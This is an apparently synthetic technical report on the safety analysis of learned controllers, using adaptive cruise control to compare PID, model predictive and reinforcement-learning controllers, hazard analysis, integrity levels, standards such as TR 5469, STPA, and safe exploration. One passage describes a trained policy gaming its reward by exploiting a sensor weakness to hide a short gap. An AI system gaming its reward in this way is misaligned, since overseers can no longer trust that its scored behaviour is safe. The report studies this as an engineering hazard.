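# Safety analysis of cyber-physical systems with learned controllers

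## How a learned controller differs from a conventional one

A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the computers that sense and steer it. Cars, aircraft, robot arms, power grids and many medical devices are examples. Safety analysis means working out how the system could hurt someone and gathering evidence that it probably will not. Engineers have long done this for controllers whose rules they wrote themselves. In a learned controller, a computer has fitted the rules to data or found them by trial and error, and the analyst cannot read the rules and reason from them.

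Adaptive cruise control is a good example because the task is small. Researchers still use it as a test case, for example in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026). The driver picks a set speed. The car under control, called the ego car, holds that speed on an open road and drops back when it comes up behind a slower lead car. A tutorial from the software company MathWorks, *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control*, uses a set speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h), limits acceleration to between −3 and 2 m/s², and defines the safe distance as 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the current speed, which comes to 52 metres at the set speed.

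The figure of 52 metres depends on how "safe distance" is defined. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu, 2026) adds the distance covered during a reaction time of 1.5 to 2.5 seconds to the distance needed to brake to a standstill at a comfortable 3.4 m/s². At 30 m/s, this gives at least 177 metres. The formula allows for a lead car that stops instantly, while the 52-metre figure is for a lead car that keeps moving. An analyst therefore has to define "safe distance" first, because it can vary by a factor of three before a controller is chosen.

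### Once round the loop

The plant is the physical thing under control, in this case the ego car with its engine, brakes and mass. Sensors measure its state. Radar, lidar or a camera gives the gap to the lead car, and wheel sensors give the speed. The controller turns these measurements into a command, such as a desired acceleration, and actuators carry out the command. In the arrangement Ben Othmane and colleagues describe, a second, lower-level controller first converts the desired acceleration into throttle or brake signals. The car speeds up or slows down, the gap changes, and the sensors measure again. In the MathWorks example, this loop repeats ten times a second.

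Every command changes the next measurement, so a controller that brakes slightly too late must then respond to a shorter gap. An analyst therefore has to judge the controller over whole runs of the loop, not command by command.

Machine learning can be used in different parts of a control loop. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) examines a cruise control system in which the ego car senses its surroundings with learned vision and a conventional controller regulates its speed. The concern here is the opposite arrangement, in which the controller that turns measurements into commands is learned.

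### Control laws that engineers write

The standard conventional controller is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Åström and Hägglund (2019) guess that industry installs billions of PID loops a year, some of them in car cruise control. The controller starts from an error $e$. When there is a lead car, the error is the measured gap minus the safe distance; otherwise it is the set speed minus the actual speed. The command is

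$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\,E + K_d\,\dot{e}$$

where $E$ is the error accumulated since the controller started (the integral of $e$ over time) and $\dot{e}$ is the rate at which the error is changing. The proportional term, $K_p\,e$, reacts to the present error. The integral term adds up past errors, so that a small error that persists, say on a long climb, produces a growing correction until it disappears. The derivative term looks at how fast the error is changing and in effect extends that trend a short way into the future. The three constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ are the gains, and engineers tune them.

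The car's braking can be calculated by hand from the gains that Ben Othmane and colleagues list for keeping a distance (0.5, 0.05 and 0.2). Suppose the gap is 4 metres too short, the accumulated error is −10 metre-seconds, and the gap is shrinking by 1 metre a second. The three terms are then −2.0, −0.5 and −0.2, so the car brakes at 2.7 m/s², and the terms show how much each error contributes to that braking.

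At each step, a model predictive controller uses a mathematical model of the plant to find the sequence of commands that minimises an objective function over the next few seconds, subject to limits such as maximum braking. It applies only the first command, then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation.

In model predictive control, the engineer writes a model of the system and an objective function instead of a formula for the command. The reasons for a command are harder to see than with a PID controller, but an engineer can still inspect what the model predicted and why the chosen command minimized the objective function under that prediction.

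### Control laws that a computer fits

A neural network is a layered mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lin, McPhee and Azad, 2019) describes a network that takes three measurements, passes them through two layers of 64 units and returns one acceleration. This network is tiny by current standards, but it has about 4,500 weights, while the PID controller has three gains.

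Imitation is the simpler way to find the network's weights. An engineer runs a conventional controller and records its measurements and commands at every step. A training program then adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the recorded commands as closely as possible. According to *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023), a study of safety analysis for learned controllers, the controller being copied is usually a PID or model predictive controller. Copying a model predictive controller can save computing time, because the original solves an optimisation problem at every step. In the simulations of Lin and colleagues, a run took 0.7 seconds of computing with a network and between 66 and 182 seconds with model predictive control, depending on how far ahead it planned. Their network was not trained by imitation, but one of the same size that was would run just as fast.

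In imitation learning, the engineer supplies a dataset. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that this dataset also serves as the specification. It fixes the desired output at certain points, but between and beyond them the output is whatever the fitting procedure happens to produce.

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. At each step the controller receives the state, which in Lin and colleagues' study consists of the gap error, the speed difference between the cars and the ego car's acceleration. It returns an action, the commanded acceleration. The mapping from states to actions is the policy. After each action the simulator returns a reward, a number that scores what has just happened, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the sum

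$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ set to 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Training took a million steps, or about 28 hours of simulated driving, and ran in 37 minutes on a desktop computer. During training, the program added random noise to the commands to find out what other actions would do, which is called exploration.

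What the engineer writes in this case is the reward. The one in the MathWorks example is

$$r_t = -(0.1\,e_t^2 + u_{t-1}^2) + M_t$$

where $e_t$ is the speed error, $u_{t-1}$ is the previous acceleration command, and $M_t$ is 1 when the speed is within 0.5 m/s of its target and 0 otherwise. Holding exactly the right speed without accelerating earns 1 point per step. Driving 2 m/s too slowly after a command of 1 m/s² earns −1.4. The safe distance comes in indirectly: when the gap falls below it, the target speed drops to the lead car's speed (or stays at the set speed, if that is lower).

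The formula has no term for a collision. Instead, the simulation stops when the gap reaches zero, which cuts off any later rewards. Other designs tie the reward more closely to the gap. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) computes a desired speed from the gap and penalises the squared deviation from that speed. Both rewards express the engineer's preference, but only an examination of the finished policy can establish whether it keeps a safe distance in every situation that matters.

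### Hazards, risks and the safety case

In this report, a hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions. General safety guidance defines the term more broadly, and the British product safety office OPSS counts any "potential source of harm". For cruise control, the obvious hazard is a gap too short for the current speed. Nobody is hurt yet, but the car will crash if the lead car brakes hard. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* treats only the collision itself as unsafe. That gives a proof a precise condition to rule out, though someone analysing hazards would want to identify the danger sooner.

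Risk combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. *Hazard and Risk*, from the Irish safety authority, uses spilled water to show how risk differs from a hazard. A barrier across the doorway leaves the hazard, a slippery floor, in place, but it lowers the risk because hardly anyone can now slip on it.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rueß and Burton contrast it with prescriptive standards, under which developers show that they followed good practice. In a safety case, developers have to make an argument about the product itself. The new United Nations rules for automated driving rely on a safety case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules apply to cars that perform the entire driving task within a defined domain. Other instruments cover driver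 assistance, such as adaptive cruise control.

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, for instance motorways in dry weather at up to 130 km/h. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of operation. It can occur within the operating domain, even in an ordinary traffic event such as a cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane. Lin and colleagues began all their training runs with the gap to the car ahead within 5 metres of its target, then tested cut-ins that left the gap 10 to 20 metres too short.

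In normal following, the learned controller's cost was 5.8 per cent above the best achievable. In cut-ins, which its training had not covered, it was 17.2 per cent above, and the excess grew as the starting gap got further from the training range. Model predictive control stayed within about 0.1 per cent of the optimum in both. The cost combines gap error, control effort and jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration), so a higher cost means worse driving but not necessarily danger. However, any cruise control sold to the public will meet cut-ins.

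### Chance and ignorance

Rueß and Burton distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation in the world. For example, the lead driver may or may not brake in the next second, and no amount of study will settle it beforehand. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about something that already has a definite answer, and more information can reduce it, at least in principle.

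Conventional and learned cruise controls both face plenty of uncertainty from chance, since the traffic is the same. The learned controller mainly adds uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Once its weights are fixed, a controller like the one in the MathWorks example is deterministic by default, so the same measurements always produce the same command. But nobody knows what the command would be for most untested measurements.

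Repeating one scenario a thousand times with varying traffic reveals a good deal about the effects of chance in that scenario, but very little about how the controller responds in others. Rueß and Burton are more pessimistic, arguing that non-determinism and continued self-learning make such systems hard to test at all. Their argument applies to systems that keep changing in service. The problem with a frozen controller is narrower but still serious, because the analyst knows the fixed function it computes only at scattered points.

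### Two concerns, stated precisely

Xie and colleagues trace the safety risks of learned controllers to the random exploration in their training and the lack of systematic explanations for their behaviour. These two causes apply to different controllers.

Random exploration is specific to reinforcement learning. A network that imitates recorded data never tries anything out, although it inherits the gaps in its recordings. Exploration ends when training ends, unless the engineers let the controller keep learning in service. The resulting policy still depends on which situations the random trials happened to reach. Lin and colleagues ran the same training three times, got three slightly different policies, and kept the best.

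The three terms of a PID controller give a systematic account of which conditions lead to which commands. Large networks lack such an account, however they were trained, even though anyone who has the weights can compute any output exactly. The usual methods of safety analysis rely on this kind of account. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), which discusses much larger networks, adds that a model's strong benchmark scores do not establish that the whole system will fail safely under distribution shift.

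Conventional software can be opaque too. Rueß and Burton cite a NASA study of hand-written software that controlled vehicle acceleration. The study found possible timing conflicts between sensor readings and concluded that the program was untestable, so nobody could rule out unsafe commands. A fair comparison uses conventional controllers as they are actually built, and some of those are much more complex than a three-term formula.

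### Why engineers want them all the same

One reason to use a learned controller is that it can need less computing than a conventional one, so it can run on cheaper hardware. Another is that for some tasks nobody can write down an adequate rule or model. Rueß and Burton consider this the main reason for using AI, which they see as suited to situations that nobody can fully describe in advance.

A learned controller may also cope better when the model used to design it is inaccurate. Lin and colleagues designed both of their controllers on a simplified car model, then tested them on a detailed simulation of a 2015 Toyota Prius that included a control delay and power limits missing from the simple model. Over three standard driving cycles, the cost function was between 7.5 and 52.2 per cent higher under model predictive control than under the learned controller, largely because model predictive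 control changed the acceleration more harshly. As they acknowledge, their model predictive controller was a basic one, and more robust versions exist.

Despite its better score, the learned controller let the ego car come closer to the car ahead than model predictive control did in all three cycles. In the most aggressive cycle, it fell as much as 2.2 metres short of the target gap, compared with 1.2 metres for model predictive control. The score weighted comfort and effort as heavily as distance, which a safety analyst would not have done.

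## Hazard analysis: the conventional steps and where a learned controller breaks them

Engineers can do much of the safety analysis of a cruise control before any controller exists. They list the hazards, write requirements, decide how dependable each protective function has to be, and work out what could make it fail. Once they have a design, they check its stability margins, trace each requirement into the program, measure how much of the program the tests run, and control later changes. Much of this practice follows IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on electronic and programmable systems working correctly.

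The standard's software rules assume hand-written programs. In January 2024, ISO/IEC published guidance on applying them to AI in *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that engineers usually call TR 5469. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

### Listing the hazards

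A hazard list for cruise control includes following too closely for the current speed and braking hard with another car close behind. Both hazards describe what the car does in traffic and don't depend on what computes the acceleration, so listing hazards is almost the same for a learned controller.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) pointed out that ISO 26262, the road-vehicle version of IEC 61508, limits hazards to harm from malfunctioning behaviour. A network that brakes late when another vehicle cuts in has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, because the computer is working, the program evaluates the network correctly, and the network computes exactly the function that training produced. An analyst who looks only for malfunctions will therefore miss this hazard.

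Salay and colleagues also wanted the definition to cover drivers who overestimate the system and stop watching the road, which can cause harm without any malfunction. They were less worried about policies that exploit a badly designed reward. In one of their examples, a car avoids the penalty for driving too close by exploiting a weakness in its sensors so that they don't detect the short gap. They considered this an ordinary fault in the reward function, which existing methods can handle once somebody has found it.

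### Requirements and integrity levels

Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* distinguishes safety function requirements from safety integrity requirements. The first specify what a protective function must do, such as apply the brakes when a collision is imminent, and the second specify the probability that it will do so. IEC 61508 expresses that probability as a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* explains that the scale used depends on how the function operates. A function that acts only when something goes wrong is rated by its probability of failure on demand, and one that operates continuously is rated by its probability of failure per hour.

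| Level | At most one demand a year: probability of failure on demand | More frequent or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

These levels apply to safety functions, and cruise control is mainly a convenience. The safety function might be a separate emergency brake. Suppose this brake fails on one demand in 1,000 and a conventional cruise control makes it necessary once every two years. The brake then fails when needed about once in 2,000 years of driving. With a learned controller that makes it necessary ten times a year, the brake would fail about once in 100 years. It would also move to the right-hand column, because it would have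 to act more than once a year. The analysis of a conventional brake therefore depends on an estimate of how often the learned controller will make it necessary.

Setting requirements also assumes that somebody can write down the correct behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain that the usual development process refines a complete specification step by step and checks each refinement against the one before. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train a model on examples. Salay and Czarnecki argue that these examples cannot replace a specification, because they leave the correct behaviour undefined in all other cases and may not represent those cases fairly.

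Their main example is perception. A cruise controller is an easier case because it receives only a few numbers, and it is easy to write the requirement that the gap must not fall below the safe distance. But that requirement applies to the whole car and does not specify what acceleration the controller should command for each combination of gap and speed. A PID controller's formula serves as that specification, but with a learned controller the analyst has nothing comparable.

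### Tracing causes

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst goes through the system part by part and writes down how each part can fail, what the failure does to the system, how serious that is and what would reveal it. The radar, for instance, might freeze on its last reading. The controller then receives a constant gap reading while the real gap shrinks, and the car brakes late or not at all. A check that the reading still fluctuates would reveal the fault.

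Salay and colleagues looked for failure modes specific to machine learning, found none, and concluded that existing failure analysis applies. Machine learning does have its own faults, such as a poor training set or an unsuitable network layout, but these can only make the network give a wrong output for some input, which is also how most other software fails.

That is correct, but "wrong acceleration for some measurements" is not a very useful row in an FMEA table. It doesn't specify which measurements, and no single part of the network corresponds to them. Guide words can help a little. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, lists the usual ones, including no, more, less, reverse, early and late. Applied to a braking command, they at least help identify distinct failures, each with its own effect on the car.

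TR 5469 also suggests applying FMEA to the training process. The parts are steps such as collecting data, labelling them and choosing when to stop training. An analyst can say how each step might go wrong and who would notice. This works better because people carry out the steps one at a time, and each has a purpose that the analyst can check.

A fault tree starts from an undesired event and works back to its causes. A collision might require that the cruise control brakes too late and the emergency brake fails. The tree joins these two failures with an AND gate, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. Late braking might come from a radar fault, a computer fault or a wrong command. These go into an OR gate, where small probabilities approximately add. The analyst assigns probabilities to the lowest events and calculates upwards.

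A manufacturer can supply a figure for the radar, because radars wear out and break at random, and records of many units give a rate. A wrong policy does not fail at random. It gives the same wrong command every time the same measurements occur. TR 5469 uses the established term systematic failure, one that follows deterministically from its cause and that only a change to the design or to a process such as manufacturing can remove. For a frozen deterministic controller, the probability of a dangerous command in a randomly chosen situation is

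$$p = \int_F \rho(x)\,dx$$

where $F$ is the set of situations in which the command is dangerous and $\rho(x)$ describes how often each situation $x$ occurs in service. The analyst does not know $F$, and $\rho$ depends on the traffic. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a city where drivers cut in more often, $p$ can rise without any change to the controller.

Hand-written software also lacks a random-failure rate, because programming errors do not come from wear. IEC 61508 and its road-vehicle version call for rigorous development instead. Salay and Czarnecki describe the principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk from software to an acceptable level, without anyone having to measure an error rate. Learned controllers differ from hand-written software because the methods that replace a rate, such as code inspection, were made for programs that people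 write and read. TR 5469 mentions statistical treatment of the AI component as an alternative, but calls it a relatively novel approach.

Multiplying failure probabilities at an AND gate can also give far too low a figure. If developers back up one network with another and train both on the same recordings, the two may fail in the same situations. TR 5469 therefore recommends considering diversity in the training data as well as in the software.

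### Stability margins

A control loop is unstable if its corrections make the error grow. Stability margins measure how far a loop is from that point. Suppose a car holds its speed by proportional control alone, with an acceleration command of $K_p$ times the speed error, and carries out each command after a delay $\tau$. This loop is stable as long as

$$K_p\,\tau < \frac{\pi}{2}$$

With $K_p$ at 0.5 per second and a delay of half a second, the product is 0.25. The delay could increase to 3.1 seconds before the speed started to oscillate in growing swings. If the delay stayed at half a second, the car could respond 6.3 times as strongly to each command before the same thing happened. Engineers call this factor the gain margin. The analyst can use these two limits to judge how wrong the model of the car can be before the loop becomes unstable.

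One pair of figures is enough only because the controller's response is proportional to the error for errors of any size. A neural network may respond gently when the gap is 2 metres too short and sharply when it is 3 metres too short. An analyst can calculate the slope of the network's response at one operating point, such as steady following at 25 m/s, and get margins for small disturbances around that point. The analyst can learn little from those margins about a cut-in that removes 20 metres of the gap in a second.

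In many networks, each unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes on positive inputs unchanged. Such a network consists of linear pieces, each with its own gains, and the analyst could in principle compute stability margins for every piece. Good margins for every piece would not guarantee stability, because a loop that keeps switching between stable pieces can still be unstable.

This step can be difficult for conventional controllers too. Limits on acceleration make even a PID loop nonlinear during hard braking, and a model predictive controller has no single gain once it reaches its constraints. In those cases engineers can usually continue the analysis from a formula or a model, whereas with a learned controller they start from the weights.

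### Tracing, coverage and change

Traceability means that an assessor can follow each safety requirement into the design and code, and each piece of code back to the reason for it. In a PID cruise control, the requirement to brake when the gap is short leads to the line that calculates the gap error and to the gain that multiplies it. In a network with 4,500 weights, no particular weights implement that requirement.

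Training data are the nearest substitute. Salay and colleagues suggest tracing high-level requirements to a specification of the data and then checking the data against it. For cruise control, that specification could require a minimum number of training runs that begin with the gap 10 to 20 metres too short. Checking for those runs would have exposed the lack of cut-ins in Lin and colleagues' training. But a complete set of scenarios does not guarantee that the policy learned the right response to each. TR 5469 also warns that data added to reduce one risk may disturb what the network had learned about another, so engineers cannot test these risk-reduction measures separately.

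Code coverage is the share of a program that the tests execute. IEC 61508 lists several versions, such as the share of statements and the share of branches. In a hand-written cruise control, one branch might handle the radar losing the lead car. If no test takes that branch, the tests don't show how the program behaves in that case.

The program that evaluates a network multiplies and adds in the same order for every input, so one test executes every statement. In common designs, the only branch checks whether a unit's input is positive, and among 128 units a single set of measurements will almost always produce both outcomes. The developers can therefore report full statement and branch coverage after one or two tests while learning almost nothing about the policy. TR 5469 accepts these measures for the code that describes a network, but adds that they are less informative than in ordinary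 code and that adequate coverage of the possible inputs can be hard to achieve.

The difficulty of checking a learned controller's commands across its input range depends on the number of inputs. A grid of 100 values for each of three measurements has a million points, and a desktop computer can evaluate a small network on all of them in seconds. With ten measurements, the same grid has $10^{20}$ points. Even with three measurements, the grid covers only individual commands, not whole runs of the control loop.

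The last conventional step is change control, in which engineers work out which parts of the program a change affects and retest those parts. Retraining, even on the same data, can alter every weight at once. Salay and colleagues note that the old and new networks may differ greatly in structure while behaving similarly. Developers can therefore infer little about the new network from evidence about the old one, and they have to repeat the tests.

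A change to a PID gain also alters the command for nearly every measurement, but the effect is easy to describe. If an engineer raises $K_p$ by a tenth, the proportional term grows by a tenth everywhere, and the engineer can recalculate the margins. A retrained policy that now handles cut-ins well may have become worse at something else, and engineers cannot tell from the weights what that is. TR 5469 recommends defining during development which events can trigger a new model and what checks must follow. Depending on the impact of the change, those checks can extend to revalidating the whole system.

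### How much of the standards carries over

In an early study from 2017, Salay and colleagues assessed which of ISO 26262's software techniques would still work if machine learning produced the component. The standard lists 75 techniques, and they considered the 34 that apply to individual components. About 40 per cent of these did not apply at all. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a neural network. Other techniques carried over directly, such as tests at the boundaries of the input range. Some needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read the program together.

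The techniques that the standard recommends most strongly did comparatively well, but mostly at the lower integrity levels, where the risk is smaller. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard require developers to meet the purpose of each technique instead of using the technique itself. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make a program clear to human readers, and other methods might do that for a network.

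A year later, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods and separated the two obstacles. They calculated what share of the methods would remain usable, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Verification here means checking a design or program against its specification by review or analysis, while testing means running the program.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
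|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

Learned cruise control is closer to the lower row, since the requirement on the gap is clear but the network is opaque. Nearly all the testing methods remain usable, but three quarters of the verification methods do not. A method counts as usable here if engineers can carry it out, even if the result would mean little. The work focused on networks trained from examples, so it did not cover the effects of exploration.

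These counts describe the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. ISO has since published a dedicated document for road vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). For industry in general, TR 5469 reviews the technique tables of IEC 61508 in a similar way. It finds that most of the techniques, including fault trees, apply to the ordinary software around and beneath a network. For the trained model itself, it describes coding standards as very difficult to apply and a formal proof of the entire AI system as hardly possible.

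TR 5469 also has a classification that IEC 61508 lacks. One of its scales is the usage level, which depends on how the AI affects a safety function. At level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system. At level B, engineers use the AI only to develop such a system. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can still influence it, for instance by changing how often the safety function has to act. Level D covers AI that is isolated well enough to have no influence on the safety function. A learned cruise control backed by a conventional emergency brake seems to belong at level C, provided it does not trigger the brake more often than the brake's designers assumed.

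The technology class depends on the available methods. Class I technology can meet existing standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods, and TR 5469 provides no way to use the technology at levels A to C. A simple model whose parameters engineers can check belongs in Class I even if a computer fitted them, while deep networks are more likely to fall into Class II or III. In its road example, TR 5469 puts a camera network in Class II because methods exist for each relevant property. This classification is not evidence that any particular network has satisfied those methods.

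In the example classification, AI at levels A to C may learn only during development, a restriction that matters especially for reinforcement learning. A controller may keep learning in service only at level D, so the safety case at any other level must be made for a frozen controller.

TR 5469 is still current, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are working on a three-part successor, TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will give examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and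 AI systems*. Developers who want binding requirements for AI in general functional safety are therefore still working with drafts.

Another option is to rely less on the learned component. Rueß and Burton suggest restricting what it may do, or going back to conventional control if a safety argument would cost too much. They doubt that this will work for highly autonomous systems. It is a reasonable choice for cruise control, where conventional controllers already work.

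### Cruise control analysed by STPA

Analysts use FMEA and fault trees mainly to look for parts that break. With Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they treat safety as a control problem and look for commands that are unsafe in a particular situation, even if every part works as designed. STPA suits a learned controller, whose typical failure is an unsafe command from working hardware.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes five steps. The analyst defines the accidents and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, looks for scenarios that could cause them, and derives safety requirements. For cruise control, the accident is a collision. One hazard is a gap too short for the speed, and the other is hard braking with a car close behind. The control structure has three layers.

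| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Set speed, on and off, pedals | View of the road, dashboard |
| Cruise controller | Desired acceleration | Gap, speed difference, own speed |
| Lower-level controller | Throttle and brake signals | Measured acceleration |

In STPA, a command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or end it too soon or too late. The braking command in this example has one unsafe action of each kind.

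| Unsafe action | Possible causes | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No braking while the gap is too short and shrinking | Radar loses the lead car in a bend; training never included so short a gap | Always brake in this state; warn the driver if the radar loses a car it was tracking |
| Full braking on an open road with a car close behind | Radar mistakes a bridge for a car; policy reacts erratically to unusual measurements | Brake hard for a car ahead only if a second sensor confirms it |
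| Braking too late after a cut-in | Slow detection; a delay in the real car that the simulator lacked | Reach full braking within a stated time |
| Braking ends when the speeds match, with the gap still too short | Reward depends on speed and not on the gap | Stay slower than the lead car until the gap is long enough |

The analyst can calculate the stated time for late braking. Suppose that a car cuts in at a distance $d$, travelling slower than the ego car by $\Delta v$, and holds its speed. If the ego car can brake at $a$, the latest moment for full braking is

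$$t = \frac{d - \Delta v^2/(2a)}{\Delta v}$$

With a gap of 25 metres, a speed difference of 10 m/s and the limit of 3 m/s² from the MathWorks example, braking uses up 16.7 metres of the gap. The remaining 8.3 metres leave 0.83 seconds before braking must take effect, or about eight steps of the control loop. Detection, computing and the delay in the brakes all have to fit into that time. Confirmation by a second sensor has to fit too, so meeting one of the requirements in the table makes another harder to meet.

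The driver would react too slowly to serve as the backup here, since Ben Othmane and colleagues allow 1.5 to 2.5 seconds for a driver's reaction. If the speed difference exceeds about 12 m/s, the formula gives a negative time, and no cruise control with that braking limit can prevent the collision. Preventing it then requires an emergency brake with more force. The calculation applies equally to a PID controller and a network.

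The last row of the table shows a problem with the MathWorks reward. Suppose the driver has set 30 m/s and the lead car is travelling at 25 m/s, so that the safe distance is 45 metres. If the ego car follows at 25 m/s from further back than that, its target speed is still 30 m/s, and it loses 2.5 points per step for the speed error of 5 m/s. If it follows at the same speed from less than 45 metres, its target is the lead car's speed, so the error is zero and it earns 1 point per step. The reward is therefore higher inside the safe distance, and it is the same at a gap of 4 metres as at 44. Tests are needed to show whether a particular training run produces a policy that follows too closely, but before training begins, the analyst already knows to test for it.

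### The training loop as a second control structure

The problem with the reward originates with the developers, who do not appear in the car's control structure. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components and found that only two modelled development as well as operation. They propose DeepSTPA, which extends STPA with control loops for the development process, and demonstrate it on an automatic emergency brake operated by a network trained with reinforcement learning.

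In a training loop for cruise control, the developers are the top controller. They choose the reward, the simulated scenarios, the amount of exploration and when to stop training. The training program is the next controller down, and its commands are changes to the weights. It receives the reward from each simulated run as feedback, while the developers receive summaries such as the average reward and evaluation results.

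The four kinds of unsafe action also apply here. The developers may omit cut-ins from the scenarios. They may supply a reward that favours following too closely, which DeepSTPA would record as an incomplete reward function. They may stop training before exploration has reached the situations that matter, and the average reward can hide this if those situations are rare. Exploration may also last too long and remain active in the finished car. This is a realistic concern because in Qi and colleagues' own model of the emergency brake, the network's output layer still selects its action according to the exploration policy. For cruise control, the developers must therefore freeze the policy and switch off the random noise before release, and someone else must check that they did.

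DeepSTPA also extends the analysis into the network, layer by layer. In the emergency brake, one cause is that the first stage of image processing moves across the image in steps too large to pick up enough detail. Analyzing each layer can help with networks that process images, but it adds little for a cruise controller with three inputs and two layers, since neither layer has a separate task that could fail.

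The requirements at the end of Qi and colleagues' example are less convincing. They address wrong estimates of an action's value by calling for more varied training data, a balance between exploring and taking the best-known action, reuse of past experience during training, and additional reward signals. These are sensible training practices, but developers could follow all of them and still produce a brake that acts too late. "Reach full braking within 0.8 seconds of this cut-in" is a better safety requirement because a test can show that the car violates it.

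The evidence that DeepSTPA finds more than ordinary STPA is also weak. Qi and colleagues compared it with an earlier STPA study of an emergency brake and rated DeepSTPA's coverage of hazards and causes as comprehensive and ordinary STPA's as partial. The ratings were their own, and they did not check either method's results against failures of a real or simulated car. They also rated DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. Its added control loops do bring in causes that a model of the finished car leaves out, as the cruise control reward shows.

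STPA does not produce probabilities. It can establish that late braking after a cut-in is dangerous, but not whether this will happen once in a thousand hours or once in ten million. If the controller has to meet an integrity level, the analyst must get the failure rate from another method. Demonstrating a very low rate by testing takes a very large number of hours.

STPA also cannot show that the list of hazards and causes is complete. Qi and colleagues cite the method's handbook as claiming that the four types cover every way a command can be unsafe. But there is no limit to the situations in which a command might be unsafe, and someone has to think of each one. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller list of causes for their example would need specialists in reinforcement learning. A network can also fail at a combination of gap, speed and acceleration that no specialist would have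 singled out.

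## Random exploration: danger in training and gaps in the finished controller

Reinforcement learning has to try commands other than the one that looks best so far, because another may be better. On a real machine, these trials can break something or injure someone. In a simulator they are harmless, but the finished policy may not suit the real plant.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration among five practical research problems. The aim is to keep exploratory actions from having harmful or irreversible consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. However, if the robot never went near an outlet in training, an analyst of the finished robot has no evidence about what it will do there.

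### How a training program explores

The simplest method, epsilon-greedy choice, needs a finite list of commands:

$$u_t = \begin{cases} \text{the command with the highest estimated value} & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \\ \text{a command drawn at random from the list} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

Suppose a cruise control picks one of six accelerations, from −3 to 2 m/s² in steps of 1. At ten decisions a second it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and with $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, about 1,800 of them are random. One in six of those is full braking, so the car brakes fully about 300 times an hour regardless of traffic. Each time, the braking lasts a tenth of a second and slows the car by 0.3 m/s.

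When the command can take any value in a range, the program can add Gaussian noise to the policy's output:

$$u_t = \pi(s_t) + n_t, \qquad n_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.5 m/s², every command differs from the policy's choice. About two thirds differ by less than 0.5 m/s², and about 97 an hour differ by more than 1.5 m/s².

An entropy bonus makes the amount of randomness part of what the program optimises. The policy outputs a probability for each command, and training maximises

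$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\bigr)\right], \qquad H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_u \pi(u \mid s)\log \pi(u \mid s)$$

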